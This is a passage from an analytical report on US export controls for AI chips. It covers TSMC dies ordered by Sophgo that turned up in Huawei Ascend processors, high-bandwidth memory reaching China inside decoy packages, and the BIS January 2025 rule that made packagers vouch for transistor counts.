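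Customers could also misstate performance. The hypothetical chip with 100,000 units has a TPP of 4,800 at 1.5 gigahertz and 4,480 at 1.4 gigahertz, and the wafers can be identical. A dishonest customer could declare the lower speed, and a foundry that never runs the finished product would struggle to disprove it. The 2023 rule defined a chip's peak rate as the highest its manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. That is reasonable for a company that advertises its chips openly and wants them to look fast, but a front company could write a brochure that understates the chip's speed.

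The foundry only partly solved its problem by doing the packaging and testing itself, because its contract could still bar it from analysing the design file. Such a contract could presumably also rule out the method that BIS had recommended in 2023 for counting transistors in borderline cases.

If the foundry did not control the packaging, a customer could order dies just under the Red Flag 19 transistor count and have an OSAT build them into a controlled product. The OSAT would know what was in the package, but BIS had written the flag for fabrication plants.

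BIS added that the risk of designers misdescribing their chips was "not hypothetical". It had seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. It named none of them in this passage, but by then dies that TSMC had made for the chip designer Sophgo had turned up in Huawei processors.

BIS concluded that controls would work better if they relied on facts that supply chain companies could verify, and it chose the manufacturing node and the transistor count. A foundry knows the node because it ran the process. It can also calculate an upper limit for the number of transistors on each die from the die's area, without opening the customer's design file. The OSAT knows how many dies it puts in each package, so the two companies can together work out a total for the package. Neither the node nor the transistor count depends on the clock speed or the designer's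 marketing claims.

This approach catches many chips that are not AI processors, since other advanced chips can also have tens of billions of transistors. BIS accepted that the broader control could capture a substantial number of low-risk transactions and provided ways to exempt them. The foundry can verify the transistor count for the dies it made, but it must rely on the OSAT's report for the total in the finished package, which is why BIS required packagers to vouch for transistor counts.

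## The TSMC dies ordered by Sophgo and found in Huawei processors, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made millions of dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Dies of the same design turned up in Huawei's AI processors, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. This is the best-documented diversion of unpackaged AI chips, and it influenced later regulation. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in a letter to BIS (2026) that the agency's January 2025 Foundry Due Diligence Rule was meant to close the loophole that Huawei and Sophgo had exploited.

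### Huawei loses its foundry and Sophgo places its orders

Huawei used to buy AI dies from TSMC openly. Its Ascend 910 processor, launched in 2019, combined a large compute die, which does the AI arithmetic, with a smaller input-output die, four HBM stacks and two blank dies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, TSMC made the compute die from 2019 until September 2020. It stopped because the United States had extended its restrictions on Huawei to chips that foreign foundries made with US technology. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

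According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei was poised to challenge Nvidia in China with TSMC-made processors when the restrictions took effect. Huawei redesigned its compute die and turned to SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, to make the resulting processor, the Ascend 910B. SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation TSMC had been making for Huawei, but only in small numbers and with many defects, so Huawei had good reason to want TSMC's dies as well.

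Sophgo was a working design company with plausible reasons to order chips. Bitmain, best known for Bitcoin-mining chips, spun it off in 2020. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that Sophgo claimed more than ten research sites across China and operations in Singapore and the United States. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) relays Chinese reports that former Huawei employees held senior posts at Sophgo when it started. This is weak evidence of a link, because Huawei is so large that many Chinese chip companies must have hired people from it.

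Moolenaar alleges in his letter that Sophgo ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, so TSMC could sell it ordinary chips. But because Sophgo was a Chinese company, TSMC needed a licence to send it any chip covered by 3A090.

The die alone seems to have been well above the 3A090 limits. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a Huawei system whose 384 Ascend 910C processors, the successors to the 910B, together perform 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is about 781 trillion per processor, which gives a TPP of 12,500. A 910C has two compute dies, so each contributes about 6,250, which is above the 2023 rule's limit of 4,800.

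Huawei therefore did not need to combine several harmless dies to get a controlled product. The deception probably concerned what the die could do, who it was for, or both. To get a data-centre chip of this size past every test in the 2023 rule, a customer would have had to declare only about a third of its real performance. If the customer claimed the chip was for other uses, declaring three quarters would have been enough. Sophgo's declaration to TSMC is not public.

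### The teardown of October 2024

In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. According to a Reuters report republished by Claims Journal (2025), TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, whose chip matched the one in the Huawei processor. In November, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of the 7-nanometre generation or newer that could be used for AI. Sophgo joined Huawei on the Entity List in January 2025.

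In October, TSMC had told the US and Taiwanese authorities about the possible diversion. It presents itself as a company that a customer may have deceived and that acted once it knew.

Sophgo said on its website that it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, that it obeyed US export controls, and that it had given TSMC a detailed report showing that it was not involved. If that is true, someone else obtained a very large number of dies made to Sophgo's order, and Sophgo has not publicly explained how. The Entity List decision does not prove Sophgo's guilt, because BIS and other agencies make these decisions without a trial.

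According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, Huawei told Bloomberg that the 910B did not exist. The same article called it hard to believe the innocent explanation that Huawei was using dies it had bought before the 2020 cut-off, because Huawei was on course to sell more than half a million processors in 2024 alone. The match with Sophgo's chip is stronger evidence against this explanation, since Sophgo did not exist for most of the time that TSMC was supplying Huawei.

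### What taking a chip apart can prove

Laboratories compare dies by opening the package, photographing the silicon and measuring it. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reports on one such comparison, made before the TSMC discovery. The compute die of the original Ascend 910 had 32 processing cores and measured 456 mm². The die in the 910B appeared to have 25 cores of a newer type and measured 666 mm².

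This showed that the 910B used a new design but not who had made the die, and the article followed the general belief that SMIC had. To identify the foundry, a laboratory needs finer detail, which it typically gets by cutting through the die and measuring its transistors and wiring. These differ between foundries even when both call the process 7-nanometre.

A teardown also can't reveal who ordered a die. Establishing that requires the foundry's records, which show whose design it was. The evidence here is fairly strong, because TSMC had no obvious reason to accept such a damaging finding unless the match was real. The teardown doesn't show when the die left Taiwan, who sold it to Huawei or how many others there were. If the dies have fused identifiers, TSMC might be able to trace individual dies to a wafer and a shipment, but it has not said publicly whether it has done so.

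TechInsights released its detailed analyses only to paying subscribers, so the public knows its findings mainly from news reports. Patel and colleagues add that the US government and others obtained 910B and 910C processors, and that every one contained TSMC dies. They do not say how many processors there were, and the processors were not a random sample. TSMC dies were probably common in Huawei's products, but this evidence does not show that SMIC dies were rare.

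### What TSMC could have known

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this chip for a company headquartered in China. The design was for AI, and there was an obvious risk that the chips would reach a company such as Huawei.

The size of the die supports Heim's view. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die of 666 mm² could have up to about 60 billion by the simpler of BIS's two methods. That exceeds the 50 billion in Red Flag 19, and TSMC would have needed a closer estimate to rule the die out.

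The flag also required the foundry to know that the product would contain HBM. A die that uses HBM needs special connections for it, and the original Ascend 910 die had four sets. TSMC could presumably have recognised them by studying the layout, but its contract with Sophgo, whose terms are not public, may have forbidden that. The flag also did not exist when Sophgo placed its earliest orders.

TSMC changed its account slightly between annual reports. The report for 2024 warned that business partners or third parties might divert chips to get around the controls. The argument that foundries may be unable to verify some features first appeared in the next year's report. The new wording fits a defence that a customer made false declarations, although neither passage names Sophgo.

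### The missing part of the route

There is little public information about how the chips got from TSMC's factory into Huawei's finished processors. TrendForce cites unnamed industry sources who say that a third party ordered the chips and had them sent to China, where someone separated them and packaged them as AI processors. CSIS also writes that TSMC shipped the chips to China, and Moolenaar's letter refers to unpackaged dies. These accounts are consistent, but none names the company that did the packaging or includes a shipping document.

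It is therefore not clear whether TSMC shipped whole wafers or separate dies, to what address, or under what export classification. It is also unclear whether Huawei, Sophgo or another company paid the packager, and whether the packager knew whose processor it was building. The number of intermediaries is uncertain too. CSIS refers to more than one shell company, while most other accounts mention only Sophgo.

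A packager working from Huawei's package design would have found it hard to believe that the chip was a Sophgo product. But if the packager was in China, it had little reason to report this to BIS.

### How many dies Huawei received

Three estimates were public by the end of 2025.

| Source | Number of dies | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | More than 2 million | Unnamed government officials |
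| Heim, quoted by Reuters, April 2025 | Nearly 3 million | Dies matching the design that Sophgo ordered |
| Patel and colleagues, April 2025 | 2.9 million | SemiAnalysis's data on chip production, with about $500 million of wafers |

The estimates are compatible, since 2.9 million is more than 2 million. The officials may have given a cautious minimum or counted only the dies they could confirm. Other sources provide less independent evidence than they seem to. For example, Moolenaar's letter refers to "millions" of dies but cites SemiAnalysis.

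The wafer spending provides a rough check on the figure of 2.9 million dies. CSIS estimates from the size of the 910B die that about 80 fit on a wafer, so 2.9 million dies would take 36,250 wafers even if every die worked. The price Sophgo paid is not public, so the table shows what $500 million would buy at three hypothetical prices.

| Price per wafer | Wafers | Dies on them | Share that must work to give 2.9 million |
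|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 62,500 | 5.0 million | 58% |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | 4.0 million | 73% |
| $12,500 | 40,000 | 3.2 million | 91% |

The estimate looks reasonable at the lower prices, but above about $13,800 per wafer, $500 million would not buy enough wafers. CSIS reports that about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies on TSMC's 7-nanometre process were free of defects in 2020. The process had matured by 2023, and a die with a few faulty cores can often still be sold or used. The check can't confirm the estimate, though, because modest changes in price or yield change the result by a million dies or more.

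### How many compute dies are in a 910C

The number of dies matters mainly because of Huawei's later processor, the Ascend 910C. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that each 910C combined two 910B compute dies. Tom's Hardware disagreed, arguing that the 910C had only one compute die, a newer one made by SMIC, and that neither the 910B nor the 910C had anything to do with TSMC. In its view, the dies that TSMC had made for Huawei's intermediaries used the old Ascend 910 design.

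TechInsights (2025) then announced in August that it had completed its initial analyses of the 910C. In October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the firm had found TSMC-made dies in multiple samples. TSMC did not dispute this. According to Notebookcheck, it responded that Huawei had made the 910C with the die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, "not with a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology", and that production and shipments had stopped at that time.

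This refutes the claim that the 910C had no connection with TSMC. It also makes a single die very unlikely, because the 910C is more powerful than the 910B, and only one of the same dies would give it little advantage. Notebookcheck also describes the 910C as using two TSMC dies. The calculation by Patel and colleagues depends on the same number. They say that 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C, which is exactly one die for each 910B and two for each 910C.

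### From dies to processors

Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910C processors survived packaging in early 2025. If Huawei used all the TSMC dies for the 910C, the result would be as follows.

| TSMC dies | Pairs | Working 910C processors at 75% survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 750,000 |
| 2.9 million | 1.45 million | About 1.1 million |

The real number of 910Cs must be lower because Huawei also used some of the dies in the 910B. If 800,000 dies went into 910Bs, the remaining 2.1 million would make about 790,000 working 910Cs. The survival rate may have improved with practice.

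Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed shipment figures in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, another SemiAnalysis report. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If each 910B uses one die, each 910C uses two, and a quarter of the 910Cs are lost in packaging, the two years' shipments would have required between 2.4 and 2.8 million dies.

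The stock of 2.9 million dies could therefore have covered almost all of Huawei's output in both years. The shipments also included SMIC dies, so some of the TSMC dies should have been left at the end of 2025. This is consistent with Patel and colleagues' September 2025 forecast that the stock would run out within nine months. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because the die count and the shipment figures come from the same firm.

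Other reports suggest a slower pace. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* summarises Bloomberg reporting that Huawei aimed to double its output of 910Cs to about 600,000 in 2026. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half the SemiAnalysis figure. If the lower figure is right, Huawei used roughly 900,000 fewer dies that year, and its stock would have lasted longer.

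### What the die bank gave Huawei

Because Huawei had a bank of dies already in China, it could keep making processors despite the export controls for more than a year after TSMC stopped producing the dies in October 2024. It could use the same die in the 910B or the more powerful 910C.

SMIC would have struggled to make 2.9 million good dies itself. CSIS's sources put its yield of fully working 910B dies at 20%, or about 16 per wafer, and its 7-nanometre output at 20,000 wafers a month. On those figures, the dies would have taken about 181,000 wafers, or nine months of SMIC's entire 7-nanometre output. The Financial Times reported a yield of 40%, which CSIS's sources disputed. At that yield, the dies would still have taken all its 7-nanometre capacity for four and a half months, leaving none for phone chips or other customers.

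Patel and colleagues conclude that Huawei's production would have been much lower in 2024 and 2025 without the TSMC dies. They also forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity to replace the dies by the end of 2025, and that memory supply would then limit output instead. If so, the diverted dies mattered mainly while SMIC was still learning to make large dies. During that period, they let Huawei sell processors at scale and gave its customers a reason to adapt their software to those processors.

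### The US investigation

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle a Commerce Department investigation into its work for Sophgo. Its two unnamed sources said the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. SemiAnalysis estimated the value of the wafers at $500 million, which would allow a fine of up to $1 billion. That estimate may not be independent of the Reuters figure, because SemiAnalysis published it a week after the Reuters report and mentioned the fine in the same passage.

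A penalty of that size would be unusual. In 2023, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei, or about 27 cents per dollar of goods. A $1 billion penalty on $500 million of wafers would be $2 per dollar. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised a "dramatic increase" in fines, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had called the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei "a huge concern".

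The case was pending while Washington and Taipei were renegotiating their trade relations, and TSMC had just promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States. Reuters could not establish how the administration would proceed.

BIS normally starts such a case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives it 30 days to respond. No such letter to TSMC is public. In its annual report for 2025, published in 2026, TSMC said it was still answering the authorities' requests for information and documents. The only material legal proceeding it disclosed was a patent dispute. It also warned shareholders that it could be in violation if a customer's product turned out to be export-controlled and TSMC had exported it without a licence. TSMC could therefore be in violation even if Sophgo had made a false declaration.

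As of August 2026, TSMC was under investigation and faced a possible fine, but no charge or settlement had been announced. Some accounts nevertheless treat the penalty as definite. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that TSMC "is being fined", and Notebookcheck later wrote that the fine had been imposed. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", but it cited only the April Reuters report, according to which the government had taken no public action. The committee was more careful in August 2026, when Moolenaar wrote that TSMC "now faces a potential $1 billion penalty".

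### Claims that Huawei still obtains parts from TSMC

SemiAnalysis has alleged that Huawei's access to TSMC did not end with Sophgo. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour that Huawei was receiving wafers through another company, but said they could not verify it. By September, they believed that shell companies were ordering two other kinds of chip from TSMC for Huawei: the switches that connect the processors in its large AI systems, and the Kunpeng 930, a general-purpose processor for data centres. They said the Kunpeng was made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which is more advanced than the one used for the Ascend dies.

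Neither product is an AI processor, so a test designed to detect AI chips might not flag the orders. It would still be illegal for TSMC to supply the chips to Huawei without a licence, because the Entity List restrictions on Huawei apply to ordinary chips too. Huawei has a clear motive for such orders, because every switch or general-purpose processor that TSMC makes leaves SMIC with more capacity for AI dies.

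The evidence is thinner than in the Sophgo case. Patel and colleagues wrote of "ample evidence" that the use of shell companies was continuing, but they presented the claims about these two products as their belief and did not identify the companies placing the orders. Moolenaar's letter says TSMC has also cut ties with other firms over concerns like those about Sophgo. Other fronts may have succeeded for a while, or TSMC may have stopped them before they received anything.

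TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, but that period includes the years in which it was making Sophgo's dies, so the statement seems to cover only direct sales or sales it knew about. Its response to the 910C teardown was more specific but addressed only the Ascend die, not the switches or the Kunpeng. A teardown that identified the foundry, followed by a search of TSMC's order records for the same design, could establish whether TSMC made their dies, as it did for the 910B.

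## High-bandwidth memory shipped to China inside other packages, 2024 and 2025

TSMC's dies provided the logic for Huawei's processors, but each Ascend 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which no Chinese company could supply in quantity. Huawei relied on South Korean memory, most of which reached China before a US deadline at the end of 2024. Some allegedly arrived later, inside packages that exporters declared as ordinary processors.

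### Why memory became the limit

A processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) compares HBM to both the stockroom and the conveyor belt of a factory, because it holds the data and delivers it. Ordinary memory sits on separate chips and reaches the processor through fairly narrow channels. An HBM stack is several memory dies on top of one another, with vertical wires running through the silicon and a logic die at the bottom that handles communication with the processor. Because the stack is right beside the processor, the two can use many more channels at once.

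Grunewald and Akula estimate that HBM makes up half the production cost of an AI chip. They report that SK Hynix, Samsung and the US company Micron produce 97% of HBM wafers. These companies finish the stacks before an assembler joins them to the logic die. Before assembly, a company can buy, store or ship a stack on its own, so the United States could control it separately from the processor.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that memory would replace logic dies as the limit on Huawei's output. They expected the company to make about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with the memory it was likely to have, but thought it could make more than 5 million if memory were no constraint. They also wrote that China had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the HBM controls, but had not asked for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns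 on wafers. The request is better evidence of a shortage than the forecast, because SemiAnalysis was arguing for stricter controls at the time.

### The control announced on 2 December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the control list as entry 3A090.c. The entry depends on one measure:

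Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

The control covers any stack with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per mm². A hypothetical 100 mm² stack that delivers 400 gigabytes per second has a density of 4. Two stacks, each with half the area and half the bandwidth, would also each have a density of 4. BIS chose density over total bandwidth so that designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

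The rule took effect on 2 December, but companies did not have to comply with the HBM control until 31 December. From then on, exporters needed a licence to send HBM to Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. They also needed one to send it anywhere else if they knew that the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those places. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese companies and approve them for plants in China owned by companies from elsewhere.

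The entry excludes a package that combines HBM with logic if the package's dominant function is processing. The exporter assesses such a package by its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, as it would any other processor. BIS said it was concerned about HBM exported alone, and that the controls on the finished product were "sufficient to address the export control concerns".

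This works for a powerful AI processor, which 3A090.a covers anyway. But neither TPP nor performance density measures memory, so a package with excellent memory and a weak processor can fall below every threshold. BIS closed one version of this gap by keeping HBM controlled when the logic die permanently attached to it is only a control interface, but it set no minimum for how useful a processor had to be.

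BIS also addressed the risk of memory going missing at a packaging plant. It created a licence exception for stacks with a density below 3.3, which lets US and allied companies send them to packagers in D:5 countries. The designer of the finished package must buy the stacks directly, and they must go straight to the plant, not through a distributor. A packager from the United States or an allied country must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other packager must return the finished packages to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside.

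A discrepancy of more than 1% is a red flag. If an exporter sends 100,000 stacks and gets back packages containing 98,500, it must resolve the difference before shipping the packages on or, if it can't, report to BIS within 60 days. The count can reveal a packager that keeps memory for itself, but not a scheme in which every stack is present and someone plans to take the packages apart later. The exception also doesn't govern shipments to packagers in Taiwan or South Korea, because HBM can usually go there without a licence.

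### Stockpiling before the deadline

Chinese companies anticipated the control and stockpiled HBM. The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* reported in August 2024 that the buying had begun early that year, and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half. According to Grunewald and Akula, the US government had been signalling the control for nine months before announcing it.

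Patel and colleagues give the most detailed estimate, that China acquired 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Of those, 7 million arrived between the announcement and the compliance date. The other rows in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| Supply | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Samsung, between announcement and compliance date | 7.0 million |
| Samsung, at other times | 4.4 million |
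| Other suppliers and routes | 1.6 million |
| Total | 13.0 million |

Grunewald and Akula reach the same total but split it differently, with 6 million stacks before the announcement and 7 million after it, all from Samsung. They may have attributed the other suppliers' stacks to Samsung, and their figures probably don't come from a separate count.

Seven million stacks in 29 days is about 240,000 a day, so Samsung must have had a large stock ready or been able to redirect memory from other buyers. Patel and colleagues suggest that it might have had memory to spare because it had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western AI chips.

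At eight stacks per processor, 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.625 million Ascend 910Cs, which agrees with SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.6 million. This total counts all the packages Huawei could start, including those that would fail. If a quarter failed in packaging, as CSIS's sources reported for early 2025, about 1.2 million would remain.

The memory also roughly matched Huawei's supply of TSMC-made logic dies. A 910C has two compute dies and eight stacks, or four stacks per die. If the 910B also uses four per die, as the original Ascend 910 did, the 2.9 million TSMC dies would need 11.6 million stacks. That would leave 1.4 million stacks, enough for only 350,000 dies made by SMIC.

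Buying HBM before 31 December 2024 did not breach the new control. The legality of Huawei's share is more doubtful, because Huawei was already on the Entity List. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung sold memory to Chinese customers who passed it on to Huawei. If the foreign direct product rule covered the memory, those transfers probably needed a licence even before the deadline. The stockpile figures don't separate memory bought for Huawei from memory that other Chinese companies bought for themselves.

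In teardowns of Huawei's 910C, TechInsights found components from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix in multiple samples, including an older generation of HBM, according to Bloomberg. The teardowns can't show whether a given HBM stack arrived before or after the deadline.

### The allegation against CoAsia and Faraday

In April 2025, Patel and colleagues alleged that HBM was still reaching China despite the control. They described CoAsia Electronics as Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China. They said CoAsia supplied HBM2E, an older generation, to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other firms. According to their account, Faraday had SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging and testing company, package the memory beside a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could recover the memory.

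Patel and colleagues suspected that the assembly was deliberately weak so that the memory would come off easily. They did not say whether SPIL knew what would happen to the packages. They called the shipments "technically allowed".

TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* reports that Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Faraday's president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering."

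By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed the flow had stopped, based on the companies' revenues returning to normal. They had disclosed it privately in late January, before publishing, and took credit for ending it. They warned that smuggled memory could have other sources.

In April they called the logic die cheap, but in September they called the chips non-functional. The difference matters because if a chip works, even slowly, an exporter can at least argue that the package's dominant function is processing. That argument fails if the chip does not work, so the exclusion should not apply and the shipment would have needed a licence.

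The September account also describes the control as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E. The control almost certainly covered HBM2E too, because BIS wrote that all stacks in production exceeded its threshold. Otherwise, CoAsia could have sent HBM2E to most Chinese buyers openly, without a decoy.

The main public evidence for the allegation is CoAsia's revenue, which jumped in early 2025, just after the control came into force. The timing is consistent with the allegation, but a distributor's total revenue does not show which products it sold or who ended up with them, and one large lawful order could produce the same jump. The later fall in revenue could mean that the companies stopped after SemiAnalysis exposed them, that an ordinary contract ended, or that the business moved to companies nobody was watching.

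The description of the product is unconfirmed, which weakens it as evidence. If it is accurate, buyers probably wanted the memory, since few would otherwise pay for expensive memory beside a cheap processor. The 16-nanometre process is not suspicious in itself, because Nvidia's Tesla P100, an early data-centre processor with HBM, was also a 16-nanometre chip. Testing a sample package would show what the logic die could do, and sales records might show whether any customer ran software on it, but neither is publicly available.

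No prosecution over these shipments is public either, and the allegation remains unproven, though it is plausible and specific. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula were still urging BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken the rules. They also wanted it to warn chipmakers and OSATs about orders for HBM in packages that make it easy to remove. The lack of a public case is weak evidence of whether the companies broke the rules, because BIS has few investigators for its workload and, if the packages fitted the exclusion, there may have been no offence to prosecute.

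### Why a package can conceal its most valuable part

Export rules generally classify a finished product as a whole. In the December 2024 rule, BIS referred to its existing interpretation on the parts of machinery and equipment. This approach is practical because the exporter of a hospital scanner might otherwise need to assess every chip inside it. But when someone buys a product to remove a scarce part, the product's classification no longer describes what the buyer is paying for.

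High-bandwidth memory is hard to notice inside another package because customs officers see one sealed component with a processor's part number and export code. Unlike the remarked chips of earlier years, the component may carry no false markings. It may contain a real processor, with accurate test results. An officer who knew the market might ask why such a weak processor cost so much, but only if the exporter had declared the full value.

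TechRadar argues that the exclusion should not cover such packages, because it is hard to call processing their dominant function when almost all their value is in the memory. This reading is reasonable, but the rule refers to function rather than value, and an exporter could reply that memory beside a working processor supports its processing. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole* is closer to the exporter's view and asks whether technically legal shipments count as smuggling.

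Even if the original export was lawful, a later sale inside China may not be, because entry 3A090.c also covers transfers within the country. Once a workshop has removed a stack from its package, the stack is HBM on its own again, and selling it to a Chinese chip company would require a US licence. BIS has little chance of enforcing this against a workshop in Shenzhen, so in practice it has to stop the package before it leaves Taiwan, South Korea or another country where it can investigate. Under BIS's January 2025 rule for packagers, the presence of HBM matters mainly as a sign of a powerful processor.

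### Stocks and domestic production by late 2026

Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM around the end of 2025. Their shipment figures for 2024 and 2025 suggest it should have lasted somewhat longer. If the 653,000 910Cs in those figures had eight stacks each, and the other 659,000 processors were all 910Bs with four each, the processors contained about 7.9 million stacks in total. If a quarter of packages failed and their memory was lost, Huawei used about 10.5 million stacks.

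That leaves between 2.5 and 5.1 million of the 13 million stacks. Some may have belonged to other Chinese companies, such as Baidu, and some may have been in processors that Huawei had not yet shipped. No public count shows how many remained in late 2026. Huawei's reported target of about 600,000 910Cs for 2026 would have required at least 4.8 million stacks. If Huawei came close to that target, it probably used most of its old stock.

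Forecasts of Chinese production in 2026 varied widely. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary working memory. That would be enough for 250,000 910Cs before packaging losses. Grunewald and Akula estimated 7 million units, enough for about 600,000 processors at eight stacks each if 70% survived packaging. They called these units dies, but the calculation only works if they meant stacks. They stressed that their estimate was very uncertain.

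News reports from the second half of 2026 fit the lower forecast better. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a much newer generation than HBM2E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, an early run before the process is fully proven, and put mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

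In late October, Hess (2026) reported in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was good. At that rate, CXMT has to start three to five units for each one it can sell. A company would normally wait for better yields, so starting anyway suggests that Chinese buyers were short of memory.

Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, found in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Yet Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Huawei had announced plans for proprietary HBM in September 2025. Grunewald and Akula thought that either CXMT or Huawei itself, with partners, might make most of it. The volumes may be small, or Huawei may have a supplier it does not want to name.

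### The smuggling reports of November 2026

In early November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a technique much like the one in the Faraday allegation, but with newer memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report. One smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for any data centre to buy. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia join Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors, and the packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers and commuters then carry them into mainland China, where workshops remove the memory and throw the processors away.

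The design firm gives the smuggler an apparently legitimate reason to order HBM in volume. A memory maker or packager that checks the customer will find a company with a product, though the product may have no real buyers. If the packages had already passed as lawful exports, it is less clear why anyone would hide them in luggage after Hong Kong. Possible reasons are to avoid Chinese import taxes and to leave no record for investigators.

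Many stacks crack or warp when the workshops remove them. If the report is right, Wang was wrong to call recovery impossible. This does not show that anyone recovered memory from Faraday's packages, however.

The trade continues despite the damage because the memory sells at high prices. A Shenzhen broker said a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a smuggler paid $500 for each stack, selling one undamaged stack in eight at that price would cover the cost of the memory, though not the packaging or transport.

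Huawei's customers now have a direct reason to buy high-bandwidth memory. According to Stan's summary, Huawei has told some of them that its next flagship processor, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. Huawei may have run short of memory, or its remaining stock may be too old for the new processor. Either way, the request would move much of the legal risk to the customers. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix added that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

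The later articles add some detail but mostly retell The Information's report, so they do not independently confirm it. TechRadar notes that the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. The Information said that the extent of the smuggling was unclear. To equip 100,000 processors with eight stacks each, smugglers would need to deliver 800,000 undamaged stacks, which would cost $3.2 billion at the broker's price. The report is evidence that a trade in recovered memory exists, but not that it has reached that scale.

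## The January 2025 rule that made chip packagers vouch for transistor counts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had let exporters judge for themselves the main purpose of a package of memory and logic. Six weeks later, in January 2025, it issued a stricter rule for logic chips, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The rule requires foundries and packagers to treat almost any modern logic chip as a controlled AI chip until a trusted company has vouched for it. Because foundries struggled to verify a chip's performance, BIS allowed packagers to vouch instead for the number of transistors in the finished package, which was easier to check.

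Companies had to comply from 31 January 2025. In a companion rule, BIS added 16 organisations in China and Singapore, including Sophgo, to the Entity List.

### The presumption and three ways to rebut it

The rule covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or a newer one, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors. These include AI processors as well as many phone processors and network chips. When a foundry or OSAT wants to ship such a chip, the rule presumes that it falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intended it for data centres. The data-centre presumption rules out the exemption for chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are meant for other uses.

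The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs. Distributors classify chips as usual, and the presumption doesn't cover finished computers. A foundry that can't rebut the presumption needs a licence to ship the chip to any country, or even to transfer it to another company in Taiwan.

| Route | Who vouches for the chip | What that company states |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | An approved or authorized designer | The chip's TPP and performance density, showing that it is outside 3A090.a |
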